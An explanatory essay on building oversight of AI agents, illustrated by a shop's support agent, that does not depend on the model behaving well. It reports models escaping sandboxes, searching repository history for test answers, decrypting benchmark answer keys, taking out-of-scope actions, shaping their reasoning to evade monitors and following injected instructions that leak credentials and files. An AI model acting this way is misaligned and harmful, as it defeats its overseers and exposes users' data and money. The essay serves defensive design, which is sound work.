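# Designing oversight of AI agents so that its guarantees do not depend on the model behaving well

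## What it means for oversight not to depend on the model

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that works on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it the task, looks in its output for a request such as "look up order 4417", carries out the request, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model's output contains no more requests. An agent can therefore affect the world only through ordinary software, which can be written to block a request.

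Oversight of an agent covers the measures people use to limit, check, record and stop what it does. Some of these are behavioural safeguards, such as training, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and a classifier that flags suspicious requests. They make bad actions less likely but leave them possible, so people who rely on them need to know how the model will behave. An architectural guarantee is a property that holds for every possible output of the model, given stated assumptions about the rest of the system. Relying on one requires knowing how the rest of the system works, which is usually easier to find out than how the model will behave.

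### A support agent and what it could damage

Picture an online shop with an agent on its support desk. The agent reads customers' tickets and answers them, looks up orders in a database, issues refunds through a payment service, and edits the repository (a folder that keeps every past version of its files) where the shop's help pages live. It is a modest job, but a good deal of damage lies within its reach:

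- It could leak names, addresses and purchase histories, by putting one customer's details in a reply to another or in a help page that anyone can read.
- It could give away money, in one large refund or in small ones across thousands of orders.
- It could harm customers through the help pages, with a false phone number, say, or a script that collects card details.
- If the payment key or the database password sits where the agent's commands run, it could send that out too, and whoever receives it no longer needs the agent.
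- Repositories often hold build scripts next to the pages. A change to one of those runs later on the shop's own servers, with whatever rights the servers have.
- If the agent consults the help pages when it answers tickets, text that lands there today can steer it tomorrow.

Most of this requires only the access the agent already has, not a software bug. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack from August 2025 that resembles the shop's situation. A malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira led Cursor, an AI code editor, to leak secrets from a repository and cloud credentials from the developer's computer. The attack required the developer to have switched off the human approval step first, as a shop does when it wants tickets handled overnight.

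### Three ways for an action to go wrong

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by where the harmful action starts. One source is a user who misuses the agent. At the shop, where the users are support staff, one of them might have the agent refund a friend, or might run a destructive command without understanding it.

An outsider can also steer the agent, usually through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions planted in text it reads. Support tickets are well suited to this because anyone can write one and the agent has to read it. An agent steered this way is compromised, regardless of the model's own tendencies.

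A model can also misbehave without being asked to. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were running on to decrypt the answer key. Better models make fewer plain mistakes, but Anthropic says they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The most extreme case is a misaligned model, which pursues goals its operators did not intend. AI control, a line of safety research, starts from the premise that a model may work against its overseers.

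In practice, the causes of harm overlap. In an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up work. It included steps asking Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 retries. The attacker was outside the session, but the instruction came from the user, so safeguards that check for departures from the user's wishes would not have detected the attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, through a limit on outgoing network traffic and a file system that kept the credentials out of reach. Both controls work regardless of who is to blame.

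### The adversary test

Suppose an adversary chose every output of the model. Does the property still hold?

We can treat the model as a function *m* that maps the text so far to the next output. A property does not depend on the model if it holds in every run of the system for every possible *m*, provided the stated assumptions about everything outside the model are true. Training replaces one *m* with a better one, and a system prompt changes the text that *m* receives. The property must still hold for every *m*, so neither can help it meet this definition.

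The shop could protect its payment key in two ways. It could keep the key in a file on the machine where the agent's commands run and use the system prompt to tell the agent not to read it. The adversary could then write a command that prints the file, and the harness would run it and expose the key. Alternatively, the shop could keep the key off that machine, so that no command run there could print it. Anthropic likewise observes that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be extracted from it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

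Keeping the key off the machine works only if the agent has no other way to obtain it. The protection fails if an old version of the repository contains a copy, or if a neighbouring server gives the key to anyone who requests it. Even when the key is secret, an agent that can request refunds can still request bad ones. The test applies to one property at a time, so a system that keeps its keys secret may still fail to control how its money is used.

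Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model to "never do X" gives a statistical assurance, which holds with some probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. If a checker is right 99% of the time, an attacker can target the 1% of cases it gets wrong. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These low rates are useful, but an agent at a support desk may face as many attempts as strangers care to make. The rates also cover only injections by outsiders, so they can't be used to estimate what a model pursuing its own goals would do.

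Published designs differ in how fully they account for this adversary. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes that once attacker-written content enters the model's context, the attacker controls the output completely. Its defence is to keep such content away from the model, relying on website owners to label the parts of a page they cannot vouch for. A misaligned model needs no planted text to misbehave, so the guarantee holds only against outsiders. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) treats the model as potentially "byzantine", meaning that it may do anything, including cooperate fully with an attacker, and counts misaligned models among the threats. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes no assumption about the model either way, and its requirements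 apply whether a forbidden action comes from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. Its case studies concern outside attackers, so it argues that the approach covers misaligned models but does not demonstrate it.

One can also run the test as an experiment. Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, bypassed the model and sent 280 hostile tool calls directly to the part of the system that executes them. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of them, so about three got through. The strictest configuration blocked all 280, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would block every harmful output, because the 280 calls are only a sample.

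### The reference monitor

The idea of a guarantee against a system's own users is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer, when many of them wrote their own programs for it. Anderson thought defences against outsiders were largely adequate, but defences against malicious users, who already had access to the system, were not. The usual remedy was to clear every user for the highest level of information on the machine, which eliminated the threat "by definition". An operator who gives a well-trained model access to everything is doing much the same.

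Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, much of it with unrestricted access to memory. A flaw almost anywhere could hand over the machine, and nobody could check it all. Anderson proposed to put the checking into a reference monitor, which compares every reference a running program makes, to data, devices or other programs, with what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

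1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it until they are sure it is correct.

At the shop, a refund monitor could be a short program between the agent and the payment service. It looks up the order itself and forwards the refund only if the total refunded on that order stays within what the customer paid. If the agent can edit the monitor's settings, the monitor is not tamper-proof. Christodorescu and colleagues report that the coding agent Amp had this flaw. Injected instructions could make it edit its own settings file and add commands to the list of those that ran automatically. If a nightly job pays out every order marked "refund due" in the database, and the agent can set that mark, the agent can cause refunds that the monitor never checks. And if the monitor asks a second language model whether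 a refund seems fair, nobody can analyse the monitor well enough to show that it is correct.

An oversight guarantee can be formally proved. *Trident* (2026) places its agent behind a deterministic monitor and proves the security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The guarantees concern the monitor and do not depend on any language model behaving correctly. The proofs are about a formal model of the system, so they apply to the running program only to the extent that it matches the formal model.

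*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the classic wording of two principles that accompany the monitor. The first, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Remembered results of earlier checks are therefore suspect, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since. *AgentKernel* (2026) applies the principle to agents, treating mediation as incomplete if the agent keeps its own credentials or has direct access to files outside the checked paths.

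Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the permissions the job needs. The support agent needs to read orders but not change them, and it needs the help pages but not the build scripts stored beside them. Without least privilege, a monitor can check every action and still allow all of them. Limiting permissions reduces both the damage a mistake can do and the number of programs that someone has to audit.

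Least privilege is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts them with phone apps, whose developers know the app's purpose in advance and can list the permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent's purpose isn't known until it receives an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right permissions cover nothing on the site except that issue and its comment box, and nobody could have specified them before the instruction arrived. Least privilege is easier to apply to the support agent, because its duties hardly change from day to day.

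### Where the trust goes

An architectural guarantee moves trust from the model to other components, which must be trustworthy themselves. Together they form the trusted base, or trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines this as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. For the shop, the base contains the host machine and the software that isolates the agent on it, the refund monitor with its rules, the database's permission system and the service that holds the payment key. The shop must also trust the staff who can change any of these. The harness belongs to the base only if some check depends on it.

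Designs vary a lot in what they have to trust. In *LACUNA* (2026), where the model writes pieces of a program, the trusted components are the compiler, the runtime that executes the checked code, and the surrounding program. The guarantees then hold for any model, honest or not. Fokou trusts an execution engine that runs in a separate process from the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* relies on an honest site owner and a correct label on every element of the page. Labelling every page correctly is a much more open-ended task than building one correct engine.

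Trusting explicit rules and their enforcement instead of the model is worthwhile if they are easier to check than the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives three arguments for explicit rules. People can read the reason for a decision directly from the rules, and they can check the rules against a specification. As long as enforcement stays correct, they can also narrow the set of permitted actions without allowing anything the rules already excluded. Retraining a model does not guarantee that previously excluded actions stay excluded.

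A serious objection is that a capable enough model will find the flaw in whatever confines it. The position paper replies that in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, where agents got past their isolation with no outside attacker directing them, the builders had not applied complete mediation and least privilege across the whole boundary. That diagnosis seems right, but it offers less reassurance about future models. A guarantee of the form "if the base is correct, then no output causes this harm" stays true however capable the model becomes, but the condition gets harder to satisfy. The same paper accepts that the model is a potential attacker of the base, which must withstand hostile requests as an operating system withstands a hostile program. Anthropic's experience suggests checking custom-built parts first, because across its products the standard isolation software held and the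 flaws turned up in what its own engineers had built around it.

### Confinement and authorization

Even a correct base leaves a further problem, which is easiest to see in two small cases.

Confinement means that an agent's effects can leave its environment only through an outside monitor, which must first release them. For example, the support agent rewrites the returns page in its own copy of the repository, and the change reaches the public site only if the monitor releases it. Whatever the model writes, customers do not see an unreleased page. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" in a closely related sense, for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it.

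In the second case, a customer writes that a €40 parcel never came, and the agent requests a refund. The order exists, the customer paid €40, and nobody has refunded it. Whether the refund should go through is a question of authorization, the decision about which of the agent's effects to release. The monitor can compare amounts, but it cannot verify whether the parcel came. If the customer is lying or the model made up the complaint, the refund still passes every check, even though confinement has worked perfectly.

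*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary of the agent's virtual machine, states what confinement and authorization each depend on. Confinement requires that the monitored channels be the only ones, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the company serving the model not collude with the attacker, though running the model inside the boundary removes this last condition. It requires nothing of the agent, which may be fully adversarial. Authorization also requires that the rules capture what the operator wants and that the agent not disguise where its data came from. A misaligned model could disguise this, for instance by spelling out a customer's address in the first letters of the sentences on a help page. Hempel and colleagues write that only confinement holds against such an agent.

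They also exclude harm done by the agent's response text alone. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, whose answer goes to the person who set the task. On a support desk the answer goes to a stranger, so the shop has to treat every reply as an effect that needs release.

Part of authorization still passes the adversary test. A rule that refers only to facts the agent cannot alter, such as the price paid or the refunds already made that day, holds whatever the model outputs. If the monitor caps total refunds at €2,000 a day, an adversary who chooses every word the model writes can cost the shop at most €2,000 a day in refunds. Such a rule cannot determine whether the refunds under the cap are deserved. *AgentKernel* classes poor decisions that comply with the policy as a reliability problem, outside its security guarantees, though the shop loses the same money however the problem is classed.

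## Sorting safeguards by what they assume about the model

An agent in daily use tends to have many safeguards, added at different times by different people, and it is rarely obvious which of them would pass the adversary test. To find out, the shop can pick one harm, such as the payment key getting out, and list every safeguard that should prevent it, along with what must be true for each to work. It can then cross out every safeguard that depends in any way on how a model behaves. Those that remain have to be enough to prevent the harm without the others. If none remain, the shop is relying on a model to prevent that harm, no matter how many safeguards it listed.

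These are the safeguards a shop might have around its support agent, with several harms taken together:

| Safeguard | What must be true for it to work | Does that include a model's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model behaves on new tickets as it did in testing | Yes |
| System prompt | The model follows the operator's instructions over anything a ticket says | Yes |
| Input classifier | It recognises planted instructions, and the model behaves well on text without them | Yes |
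| Reviewing model | A second model recognises bad actions, and nothing it reads sways it | Yes, the second model's |
| Reading the model's reasoning | The harness keeps a full record, and the reasoning reflects what led to the action | The record: no. Its usefulness: yes |
| Human approval | The person sees the real action, understands it and pays attention | Only if a model describes the action |
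| Sandbox | The isolation software works and there is no other way out | No |
| Missing credential | No copy of the key is within reach, and no reachable service hands it over | No |

A system prompt works as a safeguard only if the model follows it, which is easy to overlook because the prompt reads like a rule. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* presents guidance led by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Suppose the shop's prompt tells the agent to show customers only their own orders. Rittenhouse and Johnson would put that rule into the database query, so that the agent receives only records the customer is already allowed to open and the rule holds even if the model ignores its prompt.

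An input classifier scans incoming text for planted instructions, so even a perfect one would protect only against outsiders. A reviewing model checks each proposed action and can refuse it, so its checks also cover what a misaligned model tries to do. But this safeguard assumes that the reviewing model behaves well, instead of assuming that the agent does. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a model screening for injections can itself be manipulated by one.

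Human approval relies on the agent's honesty when the agent writes the summary that the approver reads. The approver can judge the real action if the screen instead shows the order number and amount exactly as the payment service will receive them. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the system card (the developer's published test report) for Claude Fable 5 and found a dishonesty rate of 4.6% in a test of code summaries, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Despite this big improvement, an approver who reads only the summary still depends on the agent to report honestly.

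Even a sandbox can depend on the model behaving well if commands can easily be exempted from it. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user clicking "allow" can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. The original design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed no exemptions because no component had the authority to grant one.

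Test results about a model's behavior can also be mistaken for evidence about containment. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's latest Mythos model was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. That is good news about the model's training, but the shop can't use it to judge whether its own sandbox has a hole. An earlier version, Mythos 5, took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a UK government security test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, so staying within the exercise was largely up to the model.

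### How well behavioural safeguards do

Behavioural safeguards can still be very good, as the low attack rates for Claude Opus 4.7 showed. Anthropic also reports that auto mode, which replaces many of Claude Code's permission prompts with automatic checks, stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. If each such action had an independent 17% chance of being missed, an agent that attempted ten would get at least one through about 84% of the time.

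Newer models do better on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan of 1,804 injection attacks, chosen because they had worked across several models. Against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. In the tool-use scenarios, the closest to a support desk, the rate after fifteen attempts was 0.0%.

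Those attacks were a fixed set, and according to the same document, fixed sets can give a false sense of security. Narisetty and colleagues recount how attackers got past most of twelve published defences over 90% of the time by tailoring their attempts to the defence. Earlier reports had put attack success near zero for most of the twelve. Anthropic therefore also ran tests with attacks developed against models. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the two coding tests and the computer-use test, and ten in the browser test. The added safeguards were probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

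| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, without → with added safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

Both coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Only the attacker changed, and the success rate rose about sixfold. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test because Gray Swan had trained it on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch, so the shop shouldn't expect 57% of malicious tickets to work. But it also shouldn't treat 0.1% as a property of the model that will hold against any attacker.

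The stronger test also revealed a problem with combining safeguards. A separate classifier for cybersecurity content sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have been milder, since the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Either way, an organization that lists "Fable 5.1's training" as a safeguard may be relying on a different model for part of its traffic.

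### What repetition does to a small rate

Anyone can send the shop another ticket, so the chance of success on one attempt matters less than the chance over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1−*p*)^*n*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% at ten attempts, which is a little high, and 99% at a hundred, which is far too high.

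(Narisetty and colleagues attribute these three figures to a coding test with an adaptive attacker. The system card that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 gives different results for that test: 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, when the model used extended thinking. The series at one, ten and a hundred attempts belongs to Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.)

The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attacks because it assumes that every target is equally easy to break. Suppose an attacker tries to hijack ten tasks, and each attempt works half the time on one task and never on the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 99% after a hundred attempts on each. The true average is 10%, because the attacker almost certainly hijacks the weak task but never the other nine. Repeating an attack helps mainly where the model is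 weak. If attempts on each task are independent, variation between tasks can only lower the average below the formula's prediction. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can raise it again.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a way of predicting risk. They studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to injections. They let the success probability vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is then approximately

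Γ(α+β) / Γ(β) × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The fraction in front is a constant, so what matters is the power of *N*. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the previously unbroken requests still standing. Under the simple formula, the unbroken share shrinks exponentially and soon almost vanishes. The Opus 4.5 results look much more like the slower kind of decline: the unbroken share went from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37.0% at a hundred, where the simple formula would have taken it from 62% to below 1%.

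Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that single-attempt success rates can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

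Better prediction still doesn't give the shop a bound. Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted values describe one set of requests and one method of attack, and may change when either does. The average also hides weak tasks. In the ten-task example, an attacker who discovers the weak task has a 50% chance of success from then on, rather than the 10% average.

Anthropic's coding tests show the same gap between attempts and scenarios. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. If a single success would do the shop the full damage, the probes helped it very little in that test, except perhaps by giving it time to notice the attack.

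Perfect scores require similar care to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to scenarios like the ones tested. The stronger coding attacker succeeded against the same model in all 40 scenarios, with the probes on or off. The two results don't contradict each other, because browsing and coding are different settings, but they show that a perfect score in one setting is weak evidence of security in another.

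An attacker also may not need many attempts at the shop itself, since they could practise elsewhere and then send it a single ticket. Anthropic's browser attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7, and some still worked on newer models when the added safeguards were off.

The formula treats the outcome of each attempt as random, so it does not apply to a misaligned model. Such a model could behave well a thousand times and badly on the one occasion when misbehaving served its own goals.

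### When the harmful request comes from the user

Many safeguards compare what the agent does with what its user asked for. This is a sensible way to catch prompt injections, because an agent that was asked to summarise a ticket but starts emailing files to a stranger has clearly departed from its task.

In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, safeguards based on user intent had no departure from the user's request to catch. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs, but the exercise used only one prompt, so this is not a general rate. The exercise does show that any safeguard based on user intent assumes the user's request is harmless, which belongs in the second column. A support worker can break that assumption without meaning any harm by pasting in helpful-looking instructions from an email.

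This assumption is about people, and it can remain even when enforcement moves outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues point out that systems which label data by origin usually treat the user's own input as trusted, so they mislabel pasted text from the start. The shop should therefore write down every condition, including those about staff.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so an agent might now find the prompt without a user pasting it in. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

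### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. Part of this safeguard is architectural, because if the reasoning passes through the harness, the harness can store a copy out of the agent's reach, whatever the model outputs. But the adversary in the adversary test also chooses the reasoning and can make it describe a routine refund, so the shop could end up with an exact copy of a misleading text.

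Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor when that reasoning is informative. In a sabotage test from the Fable 5 system card, as Digital Applied summarises it, the monitor caught all of the sabotage when it could read the model's reasoning, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped narrating what it was doing. The monitor presumably caught the rest from the model's actions, but catching all of it had depended on the model explaining itself.

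That habit may not last. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, as among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The evidence does seem weak, since a model that can write misleading reasoning won't necessarily do so. Illegible and unfaithful reasoning was also slightly more common than in Opus 5, though less common than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Legibility evidently varies between releases, so anyone who relies on it has to check again whenever the model changes.

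The problem is less acute with outside attackers than with a misaligned model, which might have strong reasons to hide what it did. A model that followed a planted instruction by mistake has no such reason of its own, although the instruction could tell it to hide what it did.

The monitor's effect also depends on how the shop uses its result. If the shop only uses it to hold suspicious refunds for a person, the monitor can add protection but not remove any. But if reassuring reasoning lets a refund skip a check, the model can avoid that check by writing reassuring reasoning. Classifiers and reviewing models are likewise safe to use as extra grounds for refusing, but once their approval replaces a hard limit, the limit depends on them.

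### Why keep behavioural safeguards

Boundaries on what an agent can do cannot stop some harms. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether a recalled phone charger is safe to use, and it says yes. The agent used no credentials, exceeded no spending limit and sent its answer to the right person. A rule could block all replies that mention chargers, but no simple rule can separate good safety advice from bad. The shop needs a model that is both able and inclined to answer correctly, perhaps with a reviewer checking the reply.

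The same is often true of misuse by staff. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as analysing the results of a security test. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. A list of allowed tools could hardly have separated the two, because both kinds of work use much the same tools.

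Behavioural safeguards also reduce how often anything tests the boundary, which matters because the boundary may have undiscovered flaws. Some deployments lack a good boundary. For example, an agent that works directly on someone's own files can damage whatever it has permission to edit. Anthropic says the model layer has to compensate where environmental defences aren't available.

The danger is that people will treat a model's good behaviour as a reason to remove limits. Anthropic observes that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown as agents receive more access. With the shop's refund cap of €2,000 a day, if an attack gets through on 1% of days, the shop loses at most €20 a day on average and €2,000 on the worst day. Now suppose a better model cuts the rate to 0.1% and the shop responds by raising the cap to €20,000.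 The limit on the average loss is still €20 a day, but the shop can now lose ten times as much in a single day.

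## Keeping passwords and keys away from the agent

A €2,000 daily cap on refunds works only if every refund goes through the program that counts them. Anyone with a copy of the payment key can call the payment service directly and skip the count. The shop therefore has to keep its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to a service) where the agent can't read them. The agent still has to issue refunds, so the shop puts a credential broker between the agent and the payment service. The broker runs outside the agent's environment, holds the key, and adds it to requests that the shop allows.

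### Finding every key the agent can read

An agent can read whatever the processes it starts can read, which is often more than anyone remembers giving it. Before setting up a broker, the shop needs an inventory:

1. Open a command line inside the agent's environment, under the agent's own account. Look for credentials in files, logs, mounted folders and environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the program that started it). Check whether any service reachable from there hands out tokens.
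2. Delete each credential that the agent's job doesn't require.
3. Move the rest to the broker. If a program won't start without a key, give it a placeholder.
4. Cancel the old keys and issue new ones, since copies may survive in backups or in the repository's history.
5. Repeat the search whenever the environment changes.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by NIST, the US standards agency, lists configuration files, markdown files and logs as places where people often leave keys unprotected. It also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Making a folder read-only doesn't protect the keys in it, because an agent that can read a key can copy it. Anthropic's guidance on secure deployment suggests copying only the source files the agent needs into its environment.

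Staff can also give the agent a password themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST points out that the agent could ask for credentials this way. Once a broker is in place, staff have no good reason to provide them.

The harness needs credentials too, if only to call the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, requires an agent to hold credentials that prove its identity but forbids the model any access to them. An agent can meet both requirements only if the commands the model writes can't read the harness's files or memory. If the harness and those commands share one account on one machine, the model can write a command that prints the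 harness's keys.

### One refund, step by step

Docker's *Manage credentials*, part of the documentation for a product that runs agents in isolated environments, has enough detail to follow a single request. Suppose the agent wants to refund €40 on order 4417:

1. Inside the environment, the variable that should hold the payment key holds a random placeholder. The agent's program copies it into the request header where the payment service expects a key.
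2. The request reaches a proxy, a program on the host machine that relays traffic. The proxy checks that the network rules permit the destination.
3. The proxy checks that the shop has approved this destination for this key, and that the placeholder is in the right header.
4. If so, the proxy gets the real key from the host's password store, puts it in place of the placeholder and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
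5. When the reply arrives, the proxy searches it for the key, masks any copy it finds, and passes the result to the agent.

If the agent sends the placeholder to a stranger's server, the stranger receives a useless string. The proxy also doesn't replace placeholders in the body of a request, because otherwise the agent could write the placeholder into an order note and later read back the real key.

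The weakest step is the search of the service's reply for the key. A service might repeat the key in an error message, so the proxy looks for it in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that this search can't guarantee secrecy, since a service could, for example, split the key across two fields.

As the adversary test showed, an agent cannot leak a key it never held. A broker keeps the key from the agent only if the inventory found every copy, the broker and its host work correctly, and no approved service returns the key in a form the proxy doesn't recognize.

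Most services encrypt requests with HTTPS, so a broker that is an ordinary proxy can't read them or add a key. Anthropic's guidance offers two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's environment to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the shop can write a custom tool. The agent then calls the tool to refund €40 on order 4417, and a small service outside the environment sends the real request.

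Custom tools take more work than a proxy, because each service needs its own, but one is worth writing for refunds because it can be limited to issuing them. A proxy that checks only the destination and header will add the key to any request to the payment service, possibly including one that changes the shop's bank account.

### Four current designs

Some designs leave a credential inside the environment but strictly limit what it can do. According to *Sandbox security*, OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API, the program that connects a customer's environment to OpenAI uses its own key, which code written by the agent can read. That key can only connect environments. The customer's main key, which can start sessions and call models, stays outside. For other companies' keys, OpenAI recommends a broker, which the customer has to set up.

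Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's access.

| Design | What stays outside | What the agent's code can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deployment guidance | Keys, in a proxy that can also limit destinations and log requests | No key, if the operator has removed every copy |
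| OpenAI's Agents API | The main key, and other companies' keys if the customer sets up a broker | A key that can only connect environments |
| Docker's sandboxes | Keys, on the host | Placeholders, or a real sign-in token if the operator turns on a "passthrough" setting |
| Anthropic's Cowork | The user's credentials, on the host | A session token with reduced rights |

A secrets manager, which stores keys in encrypted form, is no substitute for a broker. Many start-up scripts copy stored secrets into the agent's environment, and OpenAI notes that the agent's code can read them there.

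Keeping the shop's keys away from the agent also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying one. In a case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic key. Claude used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, at an address that Cowork has to be able to reach. Anthropic added a proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's service that lacks the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so a model that gained full control of the machine might be able to tamper with it. To guard against this kind of attack, the shop's broker should refuse or overwrite any key the agent supplies.

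### Misusing a key without seeing it

A broker adds the key to harmful requests as well as legitimate ones. For example, Docker's sandboxes support SSH, a common way to log in to servers. The private key stays on the host, but programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with it. They can't copy the key, but they can use it to log in to any server that accepts it and that the network rules allow them to reach.

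*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early version of this problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same folder. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

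The compiler was acting for both the customer and the operators, and had no way to specify whose permission to use for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy recalls that the rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and that each new permission risked creating a security hole in a previously secure program.

A support agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a customer asks for the delivery address on order 4418, which belongs to someone else. The agent requests the order, the broker adds a database password that gives access to every order, and the customer gets a stranger's address. Restricting the query to the customer's own orders fixes this only if ordinary code supplies the customer's identity, because the agent could name anyone.

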